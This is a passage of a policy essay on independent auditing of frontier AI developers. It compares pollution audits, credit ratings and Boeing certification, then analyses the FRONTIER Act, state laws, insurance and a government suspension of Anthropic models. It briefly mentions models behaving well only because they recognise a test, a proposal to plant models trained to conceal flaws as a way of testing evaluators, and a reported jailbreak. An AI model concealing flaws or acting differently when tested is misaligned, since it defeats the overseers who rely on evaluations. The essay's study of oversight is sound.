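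With a 2 per cent chance of exposure, lying has an expected cost of $10,000, less than the $50,000 cost of honesty. If the chance rises to 20 per cent, the expected cost of lying is $100,000, so honesty is cheaper.

Random assignment and central payment remove the $50,000 loss an auditor faces for reporting honestly, because the client can no longer dismiss the auditor. The client can still offer a bribe, however. Lying becomes profitable with any bribe above $10,000 if the chance of exposure is 2 per cent, and above $100,000 if it is 20 per cent. If back-checks are used without random assignment, auditors can still gain business from a reputation for leniency. Higher pay on its own would do little, because an auditor could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

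Checks are less of a deterrent when an auditor has few clients. An auditor with only two equally valuable clients can expect to profit by lying to keep one of them unless the chance of exposure is above 50 per cent, because it has only one other client to lose. Back-checks at Gujarat's rate would not deter it. AI evaluators are closer to this position because there are so few frontier developers. If developers can dismiss their evaluators, occasional checks are unlikely to deter lying.

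### From trial to national rules

The regulator began assigning auditors at random across Gujarat in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed price. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, relying mostly on assumptions about the damage pollution does. They warned that the effects might fade after two years, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

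In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require auditors to be assigned at random. The rules also forbid auditors to review their own work or hold a financial interest in the project. But they leave the audit fee to be set in later guidelines, and two other clauses refer to audits that the project's owner assigns. Unless the guidelines limit those clauses, owners may try to use them to choose their own auditors again. AI legislators could leave the same gap if they required random assignment for official audits but let developers meet the same duty with audits they had commissioned themselves.

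### Credit ratings and the change of payer

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. The company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating, so the agencies have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top ratings to bundles of mortgages that later failed. Keller Scholl describes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* how a bank that could not get the rating it wanted from one agency would go to a more compliant competitor.

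The agencies later settled with the government over inflated ratings. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts their argument that the errors were confined to these securities and came from their complexity. Thirty years of data from Moody's, one of the largest agencies, are better explained by the conflict of interest. According to InvestmentNews' *Credit raters favor companies that pay them the most*, initial ratings were least accurate for securities backed by assets such as mortgages and most accurate for municipal bonds, whose issuers typically pay agencies the least. The data don't rule out the agencies' explanation, because the lucrative securities were also harder to rate.

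A more direct test compares rating agencies paid by different parties. Egan-Jones, a small American agency, charges investors, who lose money if a borrower defaults. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charges issuers. The economists Strobl and Xia compared the two agencies' ratings of the same companies and concluded that payment by issuers inflates ratings. Duflo and colleagues note that the gap between the ratings in that study was larger where S&P plausibly had more business at stake. Egan-Jones has an interest in the study's conclusion and quotes it on its website, in *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*.

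A broader comparison contradicts the simple version of that result. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither way of paying produced stricter or more accurate ratings overall. Among the issuer-paid agencies, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate.

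Investors can want inflated ratings too. Some must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they gain when a risky bond with a high yield gets a good rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields.

These studies can't isolate the effect of who pays as well as the Gujarat trial could isolate the effect of its package of reforms, because they rely on a single investor-paid agency that also differs from S&P in size and in access to confidential information. But they cast doubt on whether changing who pays is enough when the new payer still chooses the rater and wants a particular rating.

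Charging the customers of AI companies would carry a similar risk. Businesses that build products on a model may share the developer's wish for a quick launch, and Scholl expects some would find light oversight attractive. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the legal research institute LawAI, instead proposes mandatory liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk has capital at stake. An insurer has more reason than a customer to assess a risk accurately, because it loses money when it underestimates one. But it can't lose more than its own capital or the policy limit, so it has much less reason to worry about a catastrophe whose damage would be many times larger.

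An inspector's distance from the client may matter more than who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Griffin and Tang on one agency's ratings of complex debt securities. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. This supports separating evaluators from sales staff at a firm like Accenture, but it also shows that separation has limits, because the surveillance team's better judgement did not prevent the ratings team from issuing inflated ratings.

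### Boeing employees working for the regulator

American aircraft certification goes a step further than using hired auditors, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises manufacturers' own employees to check designs on its behalf. The manufacturer pays them, but in this work they represent the government. According to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*, they have routinely done more than 90 per cent of the certification work on large aircraft for decades.

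Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software called MCAS contributed to both accidents. After an 18-month investigation, the majority staff of the House transportation committee found that Boeing's delegated employees had in several cases failed to give the FAA important safety information (AirInsight). In some instances, a delegated employee had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 that were neither passed on to the FAA by that employee nor adequately addressed in the design (Business Jet Traveler).

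The committee also blamed the FAA, whose managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Putting government employees in charge would therefore not have solved the whole problem.

In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA had the legal power to withhold approval but did not know enough to use it well. The inspector general also found that the structure of Boeing's delegated unit did not ensure adequate independence.

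Boeing's influence continued after the crashes. A Senate Commerce Committee inquiry found that the company had inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests while the regulator was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again. In 2021 an FAA manager wrote that the way Boeing appointed and managed the delegated staff gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of undue pressure on these employees, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The sum was trivial for a manufacturer of Boeing's size, but a law passed in 2020 allows larger penalties.

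The argument for delegation is serious, because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the inspector general acknowledged the FAA's excellent historical safety record. Delegation may work well when a new design resembles ones the regulator already understands. But the inspector general found, among other weaknesses, that FAA guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft models. Frontier AI changes much faster than aircraft and has no comparable safety record, so a regulator that delegated most of its testing to developers would struggle to notice what they had missed.

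Developers' staff could still run tests for a regulator, as long as the regulator employed enough specialists to question the results and repeat some of the tests. The staff would also need to be able to contact the regulator directly, and the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals suggests that they would need protection from being fired for doing so.

### What carries over to AI

The back-checks in Gujarat worked because a second team could repeat the reading at the same chimney. Parts of an AI evaluation can also be repeated. Another evaluator can run the same test on the same model, or check a company's logs to see whether it paused a training run. A model's answers vary between attempts, but a factory's pollution also varies, and the economists handled this by averaging many readings.

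The checker needs the exact version of the model and the settings that the original evaluator used. OpenAI's investigators lacked access to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. A developer should therefore have to preserve each evaluated version securely for a fixed period. Otherwise, it could make a back-check impossible by deleting that version, even for an innocent reason.

A judgement about catastrophic risk is much harder to check than a bond rating. In another invented example, an evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent a year when the true chance is 5 per cent. Even at the true rate, ten years would pass without a catastrophe about 60 per cent of the time, so a decade without one would do little to reveal the mistake. Developers also replace their models long before then. Researchers can compare thousands of bond ratings with later defaults, yet the penalties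 for the worst ratings still came years too late to deter anyone.

If back-checks cover 20 per cent of an evaluator's judgements but detect only a tenth of the dishonest ones they cover, the chance of exposure falls back to 2 per cent. The earlier calculation shows how this affects an auditor's incentives.

Overseers could partly get around this by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by the economist Rahman in which whoever employs a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a trusted body could train a model to conceal a known flaw and give it to evaluators along with ordinary models. Overseers could then identify evaluators that failed to report the flaw, whether they missed it or kept quiet, without waiting for a disaster. The test would work only if evaluators couldn't tell the planted model from the others. Overseers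 would also learn little from it about dangers that nobody had thought to plant.

Evaluators should be paid for accuracy only when someone can check their results. Even then, paying for accuracy could draw them towards easy measurements and away from vague but serious worries, such as whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. A flat fee seems safer for these broader judgements, and the best available substitute for checking them is to have a second evaluator work independently on the same question.

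### Assigning evaluators in a small market

The Gujarat trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year. AI has far fewer qualified evaluators, and many of them specialise. A lottery would have to draw within each specialty, so that it didn't assign a biosecurity group to examine a company's computer monitoring, and sometimes there would be only one candidate. Most of the protection would remain even then, because it comes from taking the choice away from the developer, which a body without a stake in the result can do by appointing the evaluator directly.

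Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex cases such as financial audits, where an auditor has to learn a client's books. A fixed term of two or three years would suit AI evaluators for the same reason. The developer should be able to object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest or poor security, but someone else should rule on the objection.

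Scholl argues that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive licensed auditors to improve their tests. The Gujarat evidence suggests that such competition can be worthless when the customer wants a favourable report, because there it helped push prices below the cost of doing the work. The body that assigns evaluators could preserve useful competition, without giving the developer a say, by assigning more work to evaluators that do well in back-checks and find planted faults.

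A central fund also looks practical for AI. Developers could pay a compulsory levy, and the fund could pay evaluators at a rate that covers thorough testing. A lower rate would encourage evaluators to skip expensive tests, as Gujarat's auditors skipped samples. The rate would also have to cover computing, which was a large expense in METR's investigation at OpenAI.

Punishing a bad evaluator may be harder than paying a good one. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000. Connecticut's new pilot scheme for licensed AI auditors allows at most five, so removing even one would be a large step. Smaller penalties would be more credible, such as withholding a fee, making the evaluator repeat an audit at its own expense, or suspending it from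 the next round of assignments.

Someone must be able to act on even an honest report, as Gujarat's regulator could. The White House Accord has no penalties, so with better auditors alone, the public might learn that a model is dangerous while its developer continues to use it. Publicity and lawsuits might push some developers to respond, but a developer could accept both if it expected to gain enough from continuing.

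## Licensed private auditors: the FRONTIER Act and the state laws

Under the FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill on frontier AI, the government would license private auditors, the largest developers would hire them, and the Secretary of Commerce could act on their findings by suspending a dangerous model. Congress had not passed the bill by December 2026, but several states had written their own laws.

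### Regulatory markets

The scheme derives from an idea called "regulatory markets". Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company the scheme would regulate, described the idea in 2023. A government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must pay one of these regulators to oversee it, and the regulators compete to develop better methods. A regulator that fails to achieve the outcomes can lose its licence. The reasoning, as LawAI summarises it, is that agencies understand AI systems less well than the companies building them, and that rules fixed in advance can't keep pace with the technology.

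Fathom, a non-profit, has turned a related proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation, which calls the private body an independent verification organization (IVO). As Scholl points out, Hadfield and Clark's private regulator could impose meaningful penalties on a developer, while an IVO's only sanction is to drop the developer as a paying client. Fathom's scheme is also optional, and a developer that opts in and gets certified receives partial protection from lawsuits.

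That protection from lawsuits could attract the wrong companies, because it is worth most to a developer that expects to be sued. It also reduces what the developer stands to lose from an accident. Under Connecticut's more cautious pilot scheme, certification would help a company in court without fully shielding it.

The FRONTIER Act adopts Fathom's IVOs but requires the largest developers to use them, and it doesn't protect developers from lawsuits. Only public officials, not IVOs, can impose penalties.

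### Who would have to comply

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that they released in June and later split into 11 bills.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. It sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers also have the duties of the lower ones.

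| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a frontier model or begun to | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an annual auditor; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
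| Very large | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

The June draft had set a single threshold of $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The new spending threshold brings in companies that train expensive models but have few customers. A developer has to meet both thresholds, though, so a rich laboratory that sold almost nothing would fall outside the upper tiers even if it used dangerous models internally.

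Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This is a serious weakness because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. If a future model became dangerous at half the current threshold, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

### Annual auditors and licensed verifiers

Each year, an auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own published framework. The auditor would have to demonstrate competence but would not need a licence. The developer would choose the auditor and could pay it, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result and neither had a financial interest in the other. The bill does not define "financial interest". Owning shares clearly counts, but Accenture could argue that its joint business with Anthropic does not.

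An IVO would have the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models it used only internally. The bill sets a weak standard, defining adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a 1 per cent annual chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so the model would pass even if the developer had refused to spend $100 million on a safeguard that would halve the risk. A better standard would also require any safeguard whose benefit to the public clearly exceeds its cost.

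A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary, would license IVOs. The June draft had given the job to CAISI, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Applicants would have to show independence from the AI industry, and later regulations would set the detailed rules on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure. But developers would normally pay the IVOs they hired, so the regulations would have to specify how much dependence on the industry's money was acceptable. METR takes no payment from developers and could probably pass a strict test, though it would need another source of money for the work.

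On access and publication, the bill would give an IVO a stronger position than METR has had at OpenAI or Anthropic:

- The developer must give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the IVO must report any material limit on what it could see.
- The IVO must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, although the bill doesn't forbid it to show its client a draft.
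- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and must describe and justify the redactions.
- If a federal or participating state official objects to a redaction, the Under Secretary can read the full report and rule on it. METR's reported terms with Anthropic include no such arbiter.

The bill leaves the minimum requirements for an assessment to the Under Secretary. Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels, which range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification, could help in setting them. Brundage and colleagues recommended the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They also wanted auditors to have technical skill, secure systems and deep access to non-public information.

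If each IVO had to state the level it reached, readers would be less likely to mistake a brief inspection for a thorough one. The bill's access rules might support the second level, but they would not reliably expose a training run the developer had hidden, because the IVO would have to know enough to ask about it.

### From a bad report to a halt

If an IVO finds that a developer's safeguards are inadequate and recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of that response, and the developer must report to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the findings. A developer that ignores these steps could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the bill does not expressly require the developer to make the recommended changes, so it could meet every deadline by explaining why it disagreed.

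Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Fathom promotes IVOs, which makes its admission that they need stronger public powers behind them more credible. In November Trahan proposed letting federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). This would fill the largest gap in the bill.

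If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, the three stages at which an overseer might need to intervene. The order would also cover modified versions and, unless it provided otherwise, later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs.

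The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, but would first have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem if there was time. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on fresh findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

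A developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the provisional order but would also decide the result. Until a final order replaced the provisional one, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The model would normally stay suspended during the case.

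This delay in judicial review is defensible in a real emergency, since a court that lifted an order too soon could not undo the harm. But it would let the Secretary halt a company's main product for about six weeks on evidence that no judge had tested. A developer competing closely with rivals could lose heavily as a result, even if it eventually won in court.

The definition of imminent risk makes this more worrying. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this would let the Secretary act on any material risk that exists today, even if the disaster might be years away. A court might insist on the ordinary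 meaning of "imminent", but developers and officials would be safer if Congress wrote that meaning into the definition.

The Secretary could also do too little. The Secretary does not have to act on an IVO's referral and may overrule the Under Secretary, who would have more technical knowledge. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, but the bill does not require the Secretary to report a decision not to issue one. Requiring a short report on each refused referral would make it harder for a Secretary to protect a favoured company quietly.

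The bill would still limit arbitrary action by making these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

### State laws and their enforcers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. It also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. Developers don't have to hire an outside auditor, so the state depends heavily on the companies' own disclosures and on employees who speak up. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

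New York's RAISE Act requires similar disclosures and incident reports, and lets the attorney general sue for penalties. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. This gives New York an agency whose staff can follow the same few companies from year to year, which California lacks. Neither state appears to give its officials emergency powers over training like those in the federal bill.

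Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of compliance with its frontier safeguards, under SB 315. The audits begin in 2028.

Two other California bills concern auditors. SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have let the attorney general accredit private bodies to set standards. Developers that met those standards would have received protection from lawsuits. LawAI reports that the bill failed this session, although at least one press report in September said it had been signed into law. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment is a weaker check than a licence because the state would not have to approve an auditor's methods first.

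The three enacted frontier laws provide little enforcement experience to learn from. As of December 2026, only California's has been in force long enough to produce a penalty. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has not begun its audits.

### Whether federal law should replace them

H.R. 9925 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. It would not affect general laws, protections for children or rules for businesses that only use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of this clause.

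States would lose the power to write these rules but keep some power to enforce them. A state attorney general who opted in could receive incident and IVO reports and sue for federal penalties. But if the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. A federal administration friendly to a developer could therefore delay a strong state case by filing a weak one.

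The ban on state rules has no separate starting date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers, however, would have a year before they needed a federal framework or audit. During that year, a state might be unable to enforce its own framework law even though the federal requirement was not yet in effect.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping effect on state laws (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). That draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the ban. H.R. 9925 would override a narrower range of state laws but has no time limit. In December Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected even to three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate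 Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

At the same event, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. This worry is reasonable for AI law in general but has much less force against frontier laws like SB 53, whose main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. His association also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

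Trahan changed her position on 19 November. Her revised outline would make the federal rules a floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force. States could still improve on a federal law that might age badly. But there would be disputes over which law is stricter, a problem that Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises. For example, a state might require more frequent audits but allow less qualified auditors. Congress could avoid many of these disputes by letting states add duties without removing any federal ones.

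### The bill's prospects and its rivals

By December 2026 H.R. 9925 had not become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative record as of September, lists the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Trahan had not released the full text of her revisions by 29 November. If the bill does not pass before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

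Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. These majorities should help Trahan's stricter version, though President Trump could veto it. Some Democrats may prefer to start again. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said in June that the original draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

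Josh Gottheimer, a founding co-chair of that commission, has a different plan. On 10 November, he and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced his American AI Security Act, which would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review powerful models before release and after substantial changes. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

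Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. He is right about clearances, because an evaluator that cannot read classified intelligence may not know which weapons problems a model would help an enemy solve. His plan also fixes the greatest weakness of the IVO scheme, which is that developers choose their own inspectors.

But the NSA would begin its review only when a developer was ready to release a model. The July attack on Hugging Face happened during testing inside OpenAI, so a review before release would have come too late. The NSA would also have little reason to examine whether a model obeys its developer, except where disobedience bears on cyberattacks or weapons. And if the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from agency delays, but a staff shortage could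 make compulsory review a formality.

The NSA also has its own interest in these models. It gathers intelligence partly by breaking into foreign computer systems, and a model that finds security holes could help it do so. The agency might want to have such a model more than it wants the holes repaired. Congress could reduce this conflict by giving a civilian agency a share in the decision.

The two plans would work well together. An IVO could monitor training and internal use throughout the year, while a government team with security clearances tested models for weapons and cyber capabilities before release.

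Other proposals would give government still more power. Senate negotiators have been working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to a Reuters report described in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed ten-year federal charters for AI companies, with inspectors who could order emergency shutdowns.

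Amodei also made proposals in June and November on testing and on a government power to block releases. His request is more credible than a demand to restrain other companies, because Anthropic would also be subject to that power. He may still expect it to hinder his rivals more, if he believes Anthropic's models would do better in the tests. Congress can judge the power on its merits and give Anthropic no part in choosing the testers.

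### Lenient auditors, scarce auditors and powerful incumbents

Scholl's main objection to IVOs is that they would do the minimum the government required and otherwise compete on speed and price. The objection applies to H.R. 9925, because the developer picks its IVO and nothing in the bill stops it from switching to another after a harsh report. The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that letting companies choose their own auditors can work very badly.

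The bill's supporters can cite two provisions in its favour. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the fault and the developer failed to fix it. This gives the IVO a good reason to put its concerns in writing. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings. If a different IVO carried it out, it could serve much the same purpose as the Gujarat economists' back-checks.

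The threat to revoke licences is less convincing, because officials would hesitate to remove one of only a few IVOs. The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, unless their wilful misconduct led to death or serious physical injury. If a dishonest IVO approved a model that then caused a $5 billion cyberattack in which nobody was hurt, the victims could not sue the IVO. Some protection is probably necessary, since few firms would accept work in which one honest mistake could bankrupt them, but it should not cover deliberate dishonesty.

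The simplest remedy is to let the Under Secretary assign IVOs to developers and pay the IVOs from a levy. The bill already has officials collect fees from large developers to cover registration costs, so a levy would not be a big change.

A shortage of auditors could delay the scheme and even exempt the largest companies from its most demanding part. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO, counted from the day the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. If officials and developers used all the time allowed, the first engagements could begin more than 18 months after the bill became law. If the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO, whether because of a shortage or out of dislike for the scheme, the duty to hire one would never begin.

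High standards for independence make the shortage worse, at least at first. The bill lets IVOs subcontract specialised work, so a biosecurity group could do one part of an assessment without building a complete audit firm. Subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules, so a developer's business partner could not easily become one. The bill also requires the GAO to report to Congress every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

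Incumbents appear to have helped shape the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiations over the Illinois law, according to Capitol News Illinois, and the reporter Rebecca Kern said they also helped shape New York's. She added that, because of their involvement, a federal bill modelled on these laws would meet less industry resistance. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, spoke of "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws set a national standard before Congress acts.

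Stigler's theory predicts this behaviour, but these laws do little to keep newcomers out, since they place their heaviest duties on the richest developers. Under H.R. 9925, a new company would not need an auditor until it had spent $1 billion on AI. The greater danger is that incumbents will keep the requirements close to what they already do. If a company writes its own framework and is audited only on whether it followed it, it would have to change little unless it had made demanding promises. Trahan's proposed power to order corrections would be a good test. If the large developers support independent audits but work to remove that power, they will have shown that they are willing to be audited but not to be ordered to make corrections.

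### Compulsory insurance

LawAI's alternative to IVOs, compulsory liability insurance, works best if insurers can price the risk. To set a premium, an insurer multiplies the chance of a claim by its likely size and adds something for costs and uncertainty. Car insurers can estimate the chance from millions of past accidents, but insurers of frontier AI have no past catastrophes to count. If ten developers each operated for five years without a catastrophe, insurers could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the annual risk per developer was below about 6 per cent, even if the risk were the same for all of them and never changed. On a policy that pays $10 billion, the expected cost could be anywhere from almost nothing to $600 million a year.

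Insurers cover some rare events, such as severe hurricanes, by using physical models in place of a long record of claims. No comparably tested model exists for AI catastrophes. Insurers could learn something from smaller incidents, but minor break-ins are little help in estimating the chance that someone will use an AI model to make a biological weapon.

Competition could make the pricing worse. If the true risk is 1 per cent a year, an insurer that charges nothing for it has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a claim. Until a claim arrives, it can undercut careful rivals and look just as prudent.

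The insurer also would not bear most of the loss. In another invented case, a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, but the policy pays at most $10 billion. A safeguard that cut the annual risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would save the insurer an average of $100 million a year and the public $10 billion. If the safeguard cost $500 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it, even though the public benefit would be 20 times the cost.

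Still, an insurer with $100 million a year at stake could afford a lot of inspection, so insurance could pay for better scrutiny than developers get now, even if premiums were partly guesswork. It is better suited to harms that happen often enough to price, such as data theft or damage from runaway agents, than to the worst disasters.

The United States has faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, reactor operators buy private insurance, share further losses among themselves up to a limit, and are not liable beyond it. A similar arrangement would give AI developers a financial stake in one another's safety. In nuclear power, though, a public regulator licenses the reactors, keeps inspectors at the plants and can order a shutdown, and insurers have never been left to decide whether a reactor is safe to run.

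## The US government as overseer: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

No American agency can shut down an AI model the way the nuclear regulator can shut down a reactor. In June 2026 the government nevertheless forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for about 18 days. It used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

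### The June executive order

In early May the White House was considering a plan to examine new models before release. Under one option, the NSA, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence would have overseen the reviews (Hatheway, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026). A draft order gave the government up to 90 days with each model. Some industry officials wanted 14, and the version Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

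The signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process and a voluntary framework. The process would measure models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA would decide, after consulting other officials, which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government early access to these models and choose the first outside users together with officials.

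The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. This clause limits only how officials may read that section, and another clause preserves the powers agencies hold under other laws. The order therefore did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls ten days later. R Street, a free-market think tank, complained that the department had imposed the preclearance that the order disclaimed. That is a fair description of the effect, though the order's wording did not rule it out.

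### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government about the launch several times and met no objection. Another source close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch.

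On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way to jailbreak Fable. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown, which makes its warning more credible. But Amazon also builds its own models, so it could have gained from a shutdown too.

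Officials spent much of the next day pressing Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took part. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

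The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person" access, "until further notice", according to the text quoted by News Times (2026). This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter did not explicitly order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

Applying for a licence might not have helped quickly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, had reportedly stopped issuing licences on time, according to a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Such delays make a licence requirement close to a ban.

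### The government's reasons

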